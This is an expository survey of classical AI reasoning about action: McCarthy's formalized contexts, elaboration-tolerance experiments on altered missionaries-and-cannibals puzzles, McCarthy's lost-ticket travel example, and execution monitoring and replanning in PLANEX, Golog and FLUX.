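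*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) works through an example in which a predicate gains an argument. The notation there is ist(c, p), for "p is true in context c". A small theory of blocks contains two rules:

on(x, y) → above(x, y)

above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z)

Neither rule mentions time. A program that has to deal with moving blocks needs the longer form on(x, y, s), for "x is on y in situation s". McCarthy kept the old rules and gave each situation s its own context, c(s), with a sentence linking the two forms:

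on(x, y, s) ↔ ist(c(s), on(x, y))

A similar sentence links the two forms of "above", and another states that everything in the small theory is true in every such context. Suppose the program is given on(A, B, S0). Using the link for "on", it infers that on(A, B) is true in c(S0). It enters that context and applies the first of the old rules to get above(A, B). It then leaves the context and uses the link for "above" to infer above(A, B, S0). McCarthy called this lifting.

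Lifting could also deal with the converted cannibal. A sentence would link missionary(x, s) to the truth of missionary(x) in the context of situation s. Old rules about a single moment, such as the one about who outnumbers whom, could then stay unchanged. Choosing missionary(x) would still have been a commitment, but an author could later relax it by adding sentences.

McCarthy wanted programs to do this for themselves, so that they would not be permanently stuck with their current concepts. He called this ability transcending a context, and his evidence that people have it was that they could imagine weightlessness. Few beliefs are as deeply rooted as the belief that objects fall, yet people imagined weightlessness long before anyone went into space. This was hard even for Jules Verne, whose travelers to the moon felt the earth's pull until they reached a turning point, and then felt the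 moon's.

In the formal version, a program's unqualified beliefs belong to an implicit outer context. The program can step outside this context by treating a belief p as the statement that p is true in that context. This puts it in a new outer context, which it can also leave, and so on without end. McCarthy regarded this regress as harmless. Stepping outside is useful only if the program also changes an assumption, for example by no longer assuming that there is gravity.

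McCarthy called the proposal's notations tentative and had not settled on a logic that would permit every step of the blocks derivation. He expected that leaving the outermost context would require changes to logic itself. Meanwhile, R. V. Guha had built contexts into Cyc, a large database of common sense knowledge, mostly as small theories of limited subjects. Four years later, in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, McCarthy and Buvac (1997) were still developing the same basic relation, with the same goal of extending limited theories beyond their original assumptions.

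Contexts answer the objection as far as it concerns the people who write theories. They can revise an early choice of concepts if they can write sentences linking the old vocabulary to the new. In the blocks example, McCarthy already knew that time mattered and supplied the links himself. A program with only the timeless rules would have to notice that time was missing, invent the longer predicate and work out how it relates to the old one. McCarthy wrote in 1993 that when and how a system should transcend its outer context was "entirely an open subject".

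McCarthy thought machine learning had the same gap. Researchers studied how programs learn, but usually gave them a fixed, limited set of concepts to learn with. In 1959 he had written that a computer cannot learn what it cannot be told. He later accepted the logician Murray Shanahan's correction that a computer can learn only what it can express in the language its designers give it.

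## How well formal languages absorbed the altered puzzles

Researchers could experiment with McCarthy's list of altered puzzles by writing a theory of the original puzzle, adding each elaboration as new sentences, and checking whether a program then found a correct plan. *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator* (Lifschitz, 2000) did this for ten elaborations, including the boat for three, the oars, the bridge, the island and the leak.

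Lee's dissertation *Automated Reasoning about Actions* (2005), which Lifschitz supervised, describes the method. Lifschitz put what the puzzles have in common into a shared set of laws. For each elaboration, he added a few sentences without changing these laws, and the program found the shortest plan. By McCarthy's standard, this was a clear success on half the list.

### Laws with a built-in exception

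The program was the Causal Calculator. McCain wrote the first version for his 1997 dissertation, according to *The Causal Calculator*, the home page kept by its maintainers, the Texas Action Group. The program's laws are causal, like the one that made a dead turkey stop walking. The underlying logic requires every fact to have a cause, but a user can exempt a fact F with the law F ⇒ F, which means that F, if true, needs no other cause. A similar law handles persistence. If a gun was loaded a moment ago and is loaded now, its being loaded needs no other cause, so only a change needs a cause from another law.

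Defaults of this kind also let an author cancel an old law by adding a new one. In Lee's version of the puzzle, the boat's limit is:

constraint capacity(boat)=2 unless ab10.

For the boat that holds three, Lee added two lines:

caused ab10.

constraint capacity(boat)=3 unless ab14.

The labels ab10 and ab14 work like McCarthy's abnormality predicate. Each is false by default, and a law applies unless its label is true. The first new line makes ab10 true, so the old limit stays in the file but no longer applies. McCarthy's limit on the boat had no exception clause, so his added sentence about a larger boat changed nothing. Lifschitz wanted to cancel the limit in the same way in 2000, but the calculator's language then allowed exceptions to only a few kinds of law, so he had to write that part directly in the underlying logic. Lee extended the language to allow exceptions to any law, and made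 every law in the shared files open to exceptions.

To find a plan, the calculator turns the laws into true-or-false statements about each time step and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for truth values that make all the statements true. With the larger boat, it found a plan for the five missionaries and five cannibals that McCarthy had thought could not cross, and verified that six of each can never cross. For the proof about six, Lee supplied the kind of condition McCarthy had said such proofs need, and the program checked it. The condition is that at least four missionaries are on the starting bank whenever the boat is there, and at most three are on the far bank whenever the boat is there.

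Lee deleted nothing, and numbered exceptions make changes to the theory much smaller and safer, but only someone who has read the theory could write "caused ab10". In conversation, a person can say that the boat holds three without knowing where the listener stores the old limit. Lee's test files also raise two numerical limits, on the boat's capacity and on the number of people.

### One action, many attributes

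Some elaborations add detail to an action. In the original puzzle, an author might write cross(boat, bank2, 1, 1) to mean that one missionary and one cannibal take the boat to the second bank. If rowing speed then becomes important, the action needs a fifth argument, and every law that mentions crossing has to change. McCarthy had run into the same difficulty with the cannibal who becomes a missionary.

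Lifschitz's remedy, which *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* credits to the 2000 paper, was to give actions attributes. The action is just cross(boat), and separate statements describe it:

to(boat) = bank2

howmany(boat, missionaries) = 1

howmany(boat, cannibals) = 1

An author who needs speed can add howfast(boat) and a law about its effects. The old laws remain correct because none of them involves speed. This method works for any detail an author can attach to an existing action, including details no one anticipated when writing the first laws. It is therefore better evidence of general tolerance than the exception on the boat's capacity, which covers only one sentence.

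### A second boat

Lee also tried a puzzle not on McCarthy's list, in which a second boat holds one person. People easily understand this change, but it exposed three assumptions in the earlier encoding.

In Lifschitz's theory, if there are x missionaries on a bank and y more arrive, there will be x + y. With two boats, z missionaries may leave as the others arrive, so the correct number is x + y − z. Lifschitz had noticed in 2000 that his approach could not handle simultaneous changes to the same number. Lee solved the problem with additive fluents, quantities whose changes the calculator finds by adding up each action's contribution.

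The other two assumptions concern what happens during a crossing. Suppose one cannibal is on the left bank. With one boat, the theory correctly rules out a crossing by two cannibals, because it would leave −1 cannibals behind. With two boats, another cannibal can arrive at the same moment and bring the final count to zero, so the theory would let two cannibals leave a bank where only one was standing.

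Suppose there are two missionaries and two cannibals on the bank. If one missionary leaves, the cannibals outnumber the one who stays. But if the third missionary arrives at the same moment, there are two of each afterwards. A rule that checks only the situations before and after the crossing therefore does not detect the danger. Lee added a count of the people leaving each bank and rules about who stays behind, and the calculator then found a seven-step plan. The same additions were useful for the versions with the bridge, the conversion of a cannibal and the missionary who walks on water.

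### All nineteen elaborations

Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, encoded all nineteen of McCarthy's numbered elaborations. They used a Temporal Action Logic, in which facts hold at numbered points in time and actions can take several time points or overlap. They organized the theory like an object-oriented program. A class, such as boats, has rules that apply to all its members. A subclass, such as rowboats, inherits these rules and can add to or override them. Each rule applies only if no subclass has overridden it. This condition works much like "unless ab10" but refers to a class and a rule by name.

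To make the test harder, Gustafsson and Kvarnström tried to ignore what they knew about the elaborations. They deliberately wrote the limit of two people into the rule for boats, and later overrode it in a subclass of boats with adjustable capacities. They also represented missionaries and cannibals only as groups of a certain size, although the puzzle with hats requires individuals. For that puzzle they kept the old rules about groups and added a class of persons, with a rule that if n people move from one group to another, exactly n individuals change groups. They admitted that a theory that used individuals from the start would have been simpler.

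The puzzle with the damaged boat tested McCarthy's idea of going into detail. In the original puzzle, the boat moves from bank to bank in one step. Gustafsson and Kvarnström added a slow boat that first moves to a place on the river and reaches the other bank later, unless there is an emergency, and they kept the one-step rule for ordinary boats.

They reported that no elaboration removed or changed any part of the original domain description, but this description contained only classes and rules. They assumed that authors would write each puzzle's particular facts from scratch, including the number of people and the boat's class. Going from three missionaries to four was therefore an ordinary edit outside the test, although McCarthy had singled it out as a change that is simple in English and awkward in logic.

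Their program solved seventeen of the puzzles. The other two, one with four missionaries and four cannibals and one with missionaries who cannot row, have no solution, but the program could not prove this. It searched only for plans of a length specified in advance, so a failed search ruled out only plans of that length.

The program also needed a controller, a set of rules about which actions to try. Two of these rules saved effort by requiring that someone always be in the boat between the start and the end, and that the size of some group change at every step. These shortcuts suited the original puzzle but got in the way of several others. With one oar on each bank, for example, the lone cannibal has to spend a step picking up the second oar, and no group changes size. The table shows some of the results, leaving out the initial step that Gustafsson and Kvarnström included in their counts:

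| Elaboration | Added to the theory | Changed in the controller | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 11 | 1.5 |
| Hats | Individuals and hats | Nothing | 11 | 6.5 |
| One oar on each bank | Oars and a limit on rowers | Picks up oars; allows steps with no movement | 13 | 2.5 |
| Bridge | A bridge with a capacity | Allows an empty boat | 4 | 1.6 |
| Leak | Bailing | Bails at every step | 11 | 1.7 |
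| Damage | A slow boat and repairs | Allows for longer crossings | 35 | 5.2 |
| Island, with four of each | Nothing | Nothing | 15 | 165.5 |

Adding the island required no new rules, only another bank and larger numbers in the puzzle's facts, but the search took over a hundred times as long as for the original. Gustafsson and Kvarnström warned that merely declaring the objects in a different order could change the times drastically. Even so, a change can be easy to add to a theory and still make it much harder for a program to find a plan.

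The controller's shortcuts were also assumptions, and the oars, the bridge and the damaged boat each required changes to them. A theory may therefore be elaboration tolerant even if the advice that makes it usable needs revision when the puzzle changes.

Combining elaborations would be harder. Gustafsson and Kvarnström's rule, like McCarthy's, is that the people in a rowboat cannot outnumber the oars, which wrongly stops three people from rowing with two oars. Rowboats and boats with adjustable capacities are also separate subclasses, and a class can have only one parent, so to describe a rowboat for three, an author would have to repeat the rules of one subclass inside the other and correct the rule about oars.

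### The same sentence, different puzzles

McCarthy's standard was that people who hear an elaboration in English agree on what the new puzzle is. The three encodings did not always agree, as the lengths of their plans show:

| Elaboration | Lifschitz | Gustafsson and Kvarnström | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| One missionary can walk on water | Not encoded | 5 | 7 |
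| There is a bridge | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Lee's plan for converting a cannibal is shorter than Lifschitz's because Lee allowed a conversion on one bank while other people are crossing. Lifschitz had asked whether the puzzle permits this and noted that his own approach did not allow it. McCarthy's sentence does not specify whether it is allowed. Gustafsson and Kvarnström chose the length of their plan in advance, so a shorter one may exist.

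That cannot explain the difference for the missionary who walks on water, since Lee's program determined that at least seven steps are necessary. A likelier reason is that Gustafsson and Kvarnström's rule lets this missionary move between any two places and counts the inside of the boat as a place, so he can go straight from one bank into a boat at the other. Under Lee's rules, he cannot walk and ride in the same step. Gustafsson and Kvarnström's rule fits the words "can walk on water" well enough, but its consequence is probably not what McCarthy meant, so being able to add a sentence without surgery does not guarantee that the sentence has the intended meaning.

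In one of McCarthy's variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, a cannibal who is alone in the boat steals it with probability 1/10. Temporal Action Logic has no probabilities, so Gustafsson and Kvarnström gave the boat a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 each time a cannibal is alone in it. The standard eleven-step plan has three of these crossings, so it would succeed with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The number gives the risk of a plan, but the boat never disappears in the theory, so the program cannot work out what the travelers should do after a theft.

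### What an added sentence can change

Counting solved puzzles is a crude measure of elaboration tolerance, and some researchers looked for a general definition. Gelfond and Przymusinska's *Towards a Theory of Elaboration Tolerance* (1996) approached the subject through logic programming before McCarthy presented his list. Tom Costello's *Beyond Minimizing Change* defines the elaboration tolerance of a nonmonotonic approach as the ways its conclusions can change when information is added.

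Costello found that almost all approaches allow new effects to be added to an action and preconditions to be dropped. Both make change more common, so they are natural exceptions to a default that things stay the same. A missing oar requires a new precondition, which makes change less common. Costello therefore also studied a default that actions have as few preconditions as possible, which is equivalent to assuming that they change things as often as possible. The alterations a theory can accommodate thus partly depend on its default.

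This definition lets researchers compare formalisms without testing them on one puzzle after another. However, it covers only additions, so it leaves out changes that require deleting an axiom, which Amir considered. It also does not measure how hard it is to find the right sentence to add, although McCarthy's definition included convenience.

*Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* is instead about reusing the work of finding a solution. It describes how abstraction in an interactive theorem prover helped find solutions in two well-known representations of the puzzle without starting over.

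### Modules and probabilities

Later languages extended the use of attributes. *Modular Action Language ALM* (Inclezan and Gelfond, 2015) treats Bob's journey from London to Paris as an instance of a general action, moving, with attributes for the traveler, the origin and the destination. Bob's journey to Paris from an unstated place is another instance, with the origin missing. The same axioms apply to both, whereas a traditional action language would need separate axioms for each.

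Inclezan and Gelfond also divide a theory into modules that authors can develop and test independently, and they list greater elaboration tolerance among the benefits. They used an earlier version of the language to describe cell division for a system that answers scientific questions. That project was larger than a river puzzle, but it mainly tested whether authors could build a big theory from reusable parts. Modules help most when a change stays within one of them. Lee's second boat affected how people were counted, who could leave and who was in danger, and a sensible author might well have put these in separate modules.

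*Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (Wang and Lee, 2019) extended an action language to actions with uncertain results. A Markov decision process specifies, for each state and action, the probability of each next state and the resulting reward or cost. Its solution is a policy that gives the best action in every state. In the paper's example, a robot has to move three blocks to another room. Each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability p. Moving a block also moves everything on top of it, so the robot can stack the blocks and move them all at once.

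If each block can have only one other directly on top of it, the three blocks can be arranged across the two rooms in 44 ways, and four blocks in 304. Someone who had written out every transition would have to start again for a fourth block. In Wang and Lee's language, a general law about blocks stacked on moving blocks covers any number of blocks, and a program generates the transitions. The language therefore handles a new block or a different value of p well but, like the others, still needs someone to add any kind of event that its laws omit.

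Wang and Lee's language is based on answer set programming, in which a rule can depend on the absence of a conclusion, much as a default does. Answer set programming is still an active method, and *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) includes it in the formal background to its work on agent harnesses whose parts can be recombined. A harness is the software through which an AI agent acts.

### Designing for a known list

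Lifschitz, Gustafsson and Kvarnström, and Lee all knew McCarthy's elaborations before they wrote their theories. Gustafsson and Kvarnström tried to ignore this knowledge, which is difficult. They left out the boat's adjustable capacity, but their original theory already had a general class of places with connections between them, which made the bridge and the island easy to add. An author who had never heard of the bridge or the island might have recorded only whether the boat was on the left or the right. Gustafsson and Kvarnström had also practiced on some of the elaborations in *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2001), a workshop version of their paper.

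Their success is good evidence that a logical theory can accommodate many different changes at once, which was not obvious when McCarthy issued his challenge. It is much weaker evidence about changes that no one foresaw. Akman, Erdoğan and colleagues (2004), in *Representing the Zoo World and the Traffic World*, encoded two worlds that Sandewall had proposed instead of choosing their own. But they could read his descriptions before writing their theories, so they tested what the language could express, not how well a finished theory could handle an unforeseen change.

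In a blind test, one group would publish a theory of the original puzzle, along with its controller, and then stop editing both. A second group, who had not seen the theory, would write new elaborations in English and agree on the correct answers. These would include irrelevant details, combinations of changes and changes that make the puzzle impossible. Other people would then add sentences to the theory to express each elaboration, recording how much of the theory they had to read and whether they had to change anything already there. A program would have to produce the agreed answers without new advice about how to search.

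None of the experiments described above was of this kind. Lee's second boat came closest, because it was a change from outside the list and it exposed faults in an encoding that had passed its own tests. But Lee both chose the change and designed the new language that could handle it.

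## From an unexpected obstacle to a new plan

In the river puzzles, authors add each change to the theory before the program looks for a plan. But a traveler often learns of a change halfway through a plan. McCarthy's example of this began as an appendix to McCarthy and Lifschitz's *Proposal for Research in the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), and he revised it as a separate note, *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (2001).

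A traveler in Glasgow has a ticket to Moscow via London. A reasoner shows that taking the two flights will get the traveler to Moscow. Someone then adds the fact that the traveler loses the ticket in London, without changing any of the earlier sentences. The reasoner can no longer show that the original plan will work, but it can show that a plan that includes buying another ticket in London will.

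### The plan and the lost ticket

McCarthy adapted Lifschitz's theory of actions, which minimizes causal connections. As in that theory, an action succeeds if all its preconditions hold, and a successful action brings about whatever it causes. McCarthy wrote a different axiom for persistence, which in slightly simplified notation is:

¬noninertial(p, a) ∧ holds(p, s) → holds(p, result(a, s))

A fact persists through an action unless it is "noninertial" for that action, meaning that the action can change it.

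No one plans to lose a ticket, so McCarthy also needed a way to represent events that happen between actions. He wrote occurs(e, s) for "event e happens in situation s" and outcome(s) for the situation after all such events are over.

If no event happens in s, its outcome is s itself. If one does happen, s has the same outcome as the situation that the event leads to:

occurs(e, s) → outcome(s) = outcome(result(e, s))

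The abbreviation rr(a, s) stands for outcome(result(a, s)), the situation after action a and any events that follow it. The facts about travel are short:

causes(fly(x, y), at(y))

precond(at(x), fly(x, y))

precond(hasticket, fly(x, y))

precond(flight(x, y), fly(x, y))

causes(loseticket, not hasticket)

causes(buyticket, hasticket)

In the initial situation S0, the traveler is in Glasgow and has a ticket, and there are flights from Glasgow to London and from London to Moscow. Circumscription minimizes four predicates (causes, precond, noninertial and occurs) and lets "holds" vary. The intended result is that actions have only the listed effects and preconditions, facts persist unless an action changes them, and no unreported event happens.

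The first flight's three preconditions hold in S0, so the traveler reaches London. The ticket and the onward flight persist, and nothing happens on arrival, so the second flight succeeds too:

holds(at(Moscow), rr(fly(London, Moscow), rr(fly(Glasgow, London), S0)))

Now someone adds the obstacle:

occurs(loseticket, result(fly(Glasgow, London), S0))

The outcome of the first flight is now a situation in London without a ticket. The second flight lacks a precondition, and the proof fails. If the traveler buys a ticket first, the precondition holds again:

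holds(at(Moscow), rr(fly(London, Moscow), rr(buyticket, rr(fly(Glasgow, London), S0))))

This conclusion is as provisional as the first because, as McCarthy and Lifschitz noted, no one can prove there will be no further obstacles. Their own axioms show how easily a condition can be overlooked. The axioms required the traveler to be in the departure city before flying, but never stated that the traveler started in Glasgow. The 2001 version adds this fact.

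### An error in the formalism

By 2001, someone had told McCarthy that his modification of Lifschitz's theory was incorrect and that he should return to the original. He had not done so, because he found the original awkward and hoped to repair his own version. He wrote that the article "has to be regarded as tentative" but did not describe the error.

The formulas have at least two faults, one of which concerns persistence. In Lifschitz's theory, whether a fact persists follows from what actions cause. McCarthy gave persistence its own predicate, "noninertial", and minimized it together with "precond", so one minimal model can have fewer exceptions to persistence but more preconditions than another. Losing a ticket changes whether the traveler has one, which requires an exception to persistence. The exception is unnecessary in a model where losing a ticket has an extra precondition, for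 example that the traveler has no ticket, because then no one who has a ticket can lose it. Removing the extra precondition would bring the exception back, so this model is minimal. It resembles the model in which the gun unloads itself, and because of it the theory does not imply that the ticket is gone.

The other fault is that McCarthy lets only "holds" vary, so circumscription compares two models only if they agree on the function "outcome". It never compares a model in which a lost ticket changes the outcome of the first flight with one in which the journey is uneventful. The reasoner therefore cannot conclude that nothing happens in London, even before anyone mentions a loss. Letting "outcome" vary would fix this, and Lifschitz's treatment of persistence would fix the first fault, so the errors do not show that logic cannot handle the story, although they show that McCarthy was still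 having trouble with unintended models 15 years after the Yale shooting problem.

### A new event or a new kind of condition

The obstacle is less unexpected than the note's title suggests. From the start, the theory includes the facts that flying requires a ticket, that a traveler can lose one and that buying one replaces it. The only new information is that the traveler has lost the ticket, so no one has to revise the theory to get from the old plan to the new one. McCarthy and Lifschitz openly presumed that a large database of common sense facts would cover buying tickets, and that a program would use those facts only when they became relevant. This is a reasonable account of how people deal with familiar trouble.

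Suppose instead that Moscow requires a visa and the theory has no term for visas. An author can still proceed by addition:

precond(visa, fly(x, Moscow))

The old plan fails because nothing implies that the traveler has a visa. To find a new plan, the reasoner needs another sentence about how to get one. The theory is elaboration tolerant enough to accept both this sentence and the visa requirement. The visa case differs from the lost ticket in where the sentences come from. An empty pocket is good evidence that a ticket is missing, but a traveler turned away at the gate has not observed a general rule about visas. From the refusal alone, the theory implies only that some event intervened or that flying has an unlisted precondition.

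The 1989 proposal includes a harder variant in which the traveler breaks a leg in London. McCarthy and Lifschitz first wrote that exactly the same treatment would work, with facts about medical care and wheelchairs in place of facts about tickets. They then pointed out that travelers don't know how to arrange these things, only that airline or airport officials can tell them. The new plan therefore has to begin with a question, and its later steps depend on the answer. The note's formulas can't represent such a plan.

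### The traveler who needs a wheelchair

McCarthy's note ends with conditions that, unlike the need for a ticket, no one would want to state, such as that the traveler is clothed, is not lame and speaks English. The obvious approach is to combine them into one assumption, using an abnormality he called ab7:

not clothed → ab7

lame → ab7

The rule for flying then has "not ab7" as its precondition, and circumscription minimizes ab7. McCarthy gave two reasons why this "doesn't work well enough". The first, which also came up with the boat that might leak, is that the author still has to name all the conditions in the circumscription and minimize their failures too.

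The second appears once something goes wrong. If the traveler is lame, ab7 is true and the theory no longer implies that the traveler can fly. Providing a wheelchair solves the practical problem, but the traveler is still lame, so ab7 remains true. An author could add an exception that lets a lame traveler with a wheelchair fly despite ab7. But the assumption that ab7 is false also ruled out problems with clothing and language. Now ab7 is true in every model, whether or not the traveler is dressed, so minimizing it gives no reason to assume that the traveler is dressed or that any of the other faults it covers are absent.

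McCarthy suggested limiting the first problem with scope, an idea developed by Etherington, Kraus and Perlis that restricts the things a default covers. For the second, he proposed giving ab7 a parameter for particular exceptions and requiring that no exception remain unresolved. Lameness would then be an exception that a wheelchair resolves, and the reasoner would still assume there were no others. This is close to his 1980 treatment of obstacles as things that can be named and counted. He wrote that both proposals still needed details.

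### Triangle tables and a robot that checks

The note also doesn't explain how the traveler discovers the loss. A person types in the sentence about the lost ticket, and the reasoner accepts it. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had faced this problem almost two decades before the 1989 proposal, because their robot Shakey had to carry out its plans among real boxes and doors.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX, a program that supervised Shakey's actions. The planner, STRIPS, represented each action by its preconditions, a list of facts to delete, and a list of facts to add. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how the two programs worked together.

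In the simplest example, Shakey is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2, through door D1. STRIPS finds a plan in which Shakey goes through D1 into R2, then pushes Box1 back through D1 into R1. It stores the plan in a triangle table, which records the facts each step needs and whether they come from the initial situation or from an earlier step. From this table PLANEX can read off a "kernel" for each stage of the plan. The kernel contains the facts that must be true at that stage for the rest of the plan to work, except those that the remaining steps will bring about. The last kernel, which applies after the final step, is the goal.

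After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels against its current model of the world, starting from the goal and working backwards. It acts on the first one it finds to be true:

| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Box1 is a box and is in R1 | Stops, because the goal is achieved |
| 2 | Box1 is a box and is in R2; the robot is in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Pushes Box1 through D1 |
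| 1 | Box1 is a box and is in R2; the robot is in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Goes through D1 |
| None | | Calls STRIPS for a new plan |

If everything goes well, PLANEX carries out the two steps in order. If the box slips off the push bar and stays in R2 with the robot, kernel 2 is still true and the robot pushes again. If the robot arrives in R1 without the box, kernel 1 is true and it goes back. If someone else has already moved the box to R1, PLANEX finds kernel 3 first and stops.

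The stored plan is also more general than the one STRIPS first produced. STRIPS replaces particular rooms and doors with variables wherever the plan does not depend on them, so PLANEX can look for another way to make a kernel true. In one experiment, the robot was crossing a second room to reach a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found a different instance of the first kernel, and the robot went through a fourth room instead.

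Fikes and colleagues avoided planning from scratch after each step because planning was slow. Their test environment had seven rooms and eight doors and took about 160 axioms to describe. Without stored plans, STRIPS needed more than twelve minutes to find one seven-step plan. A recent blog post, also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that two ideas from the 1972 paper, generalizing plans and working backwards from the goal, helped a new system outperform the best existing planners.

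Kernels would help McCarthy's traveler replan after losing the ticket. The kernel for the second flight requires that the traveler is in London with a ticket and that there is a flight to Moscow. A traveler who checked these facts before going to the gate would discover that the ticket was missing, find that no kernel was true, and make a new plan. This check works however the ticket was lost, so PLANEX does not need a list of possible causes.

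The procedure still depends on the list of preconditions. Suppose Box1 is stuck to the floor. Every fact in kernel 2 is true, so the robot pushes. The box does not move, kernel 2 is still true, and the robot pushes again. Nothing in the procedure as Fikes and colleagues describe it would make the robot give up, because the plan should work according to the model.

### Repairing a Golog program

Golog is a language for writing robot programs, based on the situation calculus. Its programs can leave choices open, such as which of several blocks to pick up, and an interpreter makes those choices by reasoning about actions. In *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (1998), De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski added a way for these programs to recover from outside interference. They considered asking programmers to anticipate every discrepancy between the robot's model and the world,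 but thought such programs would be difficult to write. A programmer attempting this would face the qualification problem.

Their monitor runs after each step. If an outside event has occurred, the monitor tests whether the rest of the program can still finish and reach its goal. If so, the event is irrelevant and the robot continues. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of actions that would let the rest of the program succeed. It tries each action alone, then every sequence of two, and so on. This search is simple but can be slow, because with 50 actions to choose from at each step, there are 125,000 sequences of three.

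In their demonstration, a program has to build a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" or "paris". No block has a "p", so the interpreter chooses "rome". An opponent then piles other blocks onto some that the robot might use. The first disturbance leaves enough blocks uncovered, so the monitor does nothing. The second puts an "r" on the last available "o", and the monitor inserts one action to move it off. Later the opponent stacks three blocks on the "o" that the robot needs, and the monitor inserts three actions to clear it.

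De Giacomo and colleagues assumed that the robot observes every outside event. They acknowledged that this seems dubious, since people usually see only the effects. For example, no one sees Fido eat the sandwich, but they can see that it is no longer on the table. To handle such cases, they let the robot sense facts and invent a fictitious action to account for each difference from its model. This makes the model match what the robot senses but doesn't explain the difference. If a block is glued to the table, the robot will interpret its failed attempt to move the block as a successful move followed by a fictitious action that put it back. The shortest repair is to move it again, so the robot can get stuck repeating the attempt, as PLANEX could.

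The monitor also handles helpful outside events worse than PLANEX does. If an outside event completes the tower, the monitor may add actions so that the old program can run, because it does not first check whether the goal is already true. The approach did, however, let De Giacomo and colleagues state precisely, within the situation calculus, what makes a monitor correct. The later framework in *Portable High-level Agent Programming with golog++* keeps facts about the task separate from details specific to the machine that carries it out.

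### Explaining a failure in FLUX

A robot that keeps pushing a stuck box needs to doubt one of its assumptions, and FLUX, a programming language for agents that reason about actions, lets it do so. The theory behind this comes from Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* (2001), which develops his earlier idea that an abnormality needs a cause. He argued that an unlikely obstacle should not be an ordinary precondition, because it could appear after the agent has checked for it. For example, someone could put a potato in a car's tailpipe while the driver walks from the tailpipe to the front door.

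In the same year, Martin and Thielscher turned the theory into a working program in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*. An abnormality in FLUX has two parts, the missing property and the cause. For instance, Ab(movable(A), glued) means that block A cannot be moved because it is glued down. The cause can also be an unspecified outside cause, so the program can represent a block that cannot be moved for reasons no one has thought of. By default, the program assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that no outside cause produces any later.

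Suppose the robot Robbie tries to move block A and fails. The rule for moving has two unlikely ways to fail, an immovable block and a broken gripper. The program searches for an explanation as follows:

1. It withdraws one default assumption, such as that A is movable, and keeps all the others.
2. It replays the actions carried out so far under this revised set of assumptions.
3. It checks whether the result accounts for the failure and for every earlier observation on record.
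4. If so, it accepts the explanation, updates its description of the current situation and plans again from there. If not, it restores the assumption and withdraws another.

Whoever writes the theory ranks the explanations by likelihood, and the program tries the likelier ones first. In the blocks example, a broken gripper is ranked likelier than an immovable block. But if the record already includes one broken gripper, an immovable block is ranked likelier than a second broken gripper.

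This answers much of McCarthy's question about the wheelchair. Each default in the program can fail separately, so the others still hold when one does. A separate causal rule removes the abnormality when its cause is gone, so a block freed from the glue becomes movable again. A programmer could treat lameness the same way by adding a rule that a wheelchair removes that obstacle to boarding. The traveler would then be able to fly, and the default that the traveler is clothed would still hold.

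Martin and Thielscher tested the program on a small LEGO robot with a light sensor and a push button. It delivered objects between "offices", which were bright markers joined by black lines on a sheet of cardboard. At one point something went wrong, and the program worked out that the robot had missed a marker long before. From this it inferred where the robot was and made a new plan. Neither PLANEX nor the Golog monitor looks for earlier mistakes of this kind. The test was small and covered only two kinds of abnormality, and Martin and Thielscher gave no success rates.

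The search also assumes that withdrawing one default will usually be enough, and that the author can rank the possible faults. In *A Robot Control System Integrating Reactive Control, Reasoning, and Execution Monitoring*, Großmann, Henschel and Thielscher (2003) replaced some of this guesswork with sensor data, using probabilities to update the logical model after an action failed. In *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003) say their related system is for "known structured environments". Vo and Foo wrote that researchers had largely ignored the qualification problem, with Thielscher among the few exceptions, and that some wanted to solve the frame problem first.

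### Assume, act, notice, explain, replan

Together, these systems give a cycle for an agent whose plans can fail. McCarthy's note covers the first step and part of the last, and FLUX is the only one of them that covers all five:

| Step | What logic supplied | What needed sensing or search |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing unlisted is wrong | Circumscription or default rules, and a proof that the plan should work | Search to find the plan |
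| Act | A description of the expected result | Motors and routines that carry out the action |
| Notice a discrepancy | The facts worth checking, such as those in a kernel | Sensors to establish whether they are true |
| Explain it | A test of whether a proposed fault fits the observations | Search through the possible faults, in an order the author chose |
| Replan | A proof that the new plan should work | Search for the new plan or the shortest repair |

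PLANEX and the Golog monitor replan as soon as they notice a problem, without first diagnosing its cause. This is sensible when a box has been moved, because where the box is now matters more than how it got there, but it is a poor policy when the same fault will make the next attempt fail.

Even the full cycle works only with faults that the theory can express. FLUX can conclude that a block is immovable for an unknown reason because its author wrote "movable" into the rule, but it cannot discover that flights to Moscow require a visa if its theory has no term for visas. Fikes and colleagues described a related gap in 1972. If an action consistently fails to have an effect that the model predicts, the system could drop the effect from the model, add a precondition under which it does occur, or change the robot's routine so that the action works as described. They offered no algorithm for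 any of these, and remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, since a simulated one does whatever its model predicts.

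## Probability as an alternative to default assumptions

Martin and Thielscher's robot tried the more likely explanations of a failure first, in an order its programmers had set. Such an order is enough to choose between a broken gripper and a stuck block, but not to judge whether a plan is too risky to start, because that depends on how likely the faults are and how much harm they would do. Probabilities can be used for both tasks, and some researchers thought probability theory made default assumptions unnecessary.

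### The normal picture comes first

McCarthy had already answered people who wanted to treat the unmentioned bridge as merely improbable in *Missionaries and Cannibals*. He first argued that the puzzle's whole scenario, with its peculiar cannibals, has no probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that scenario.

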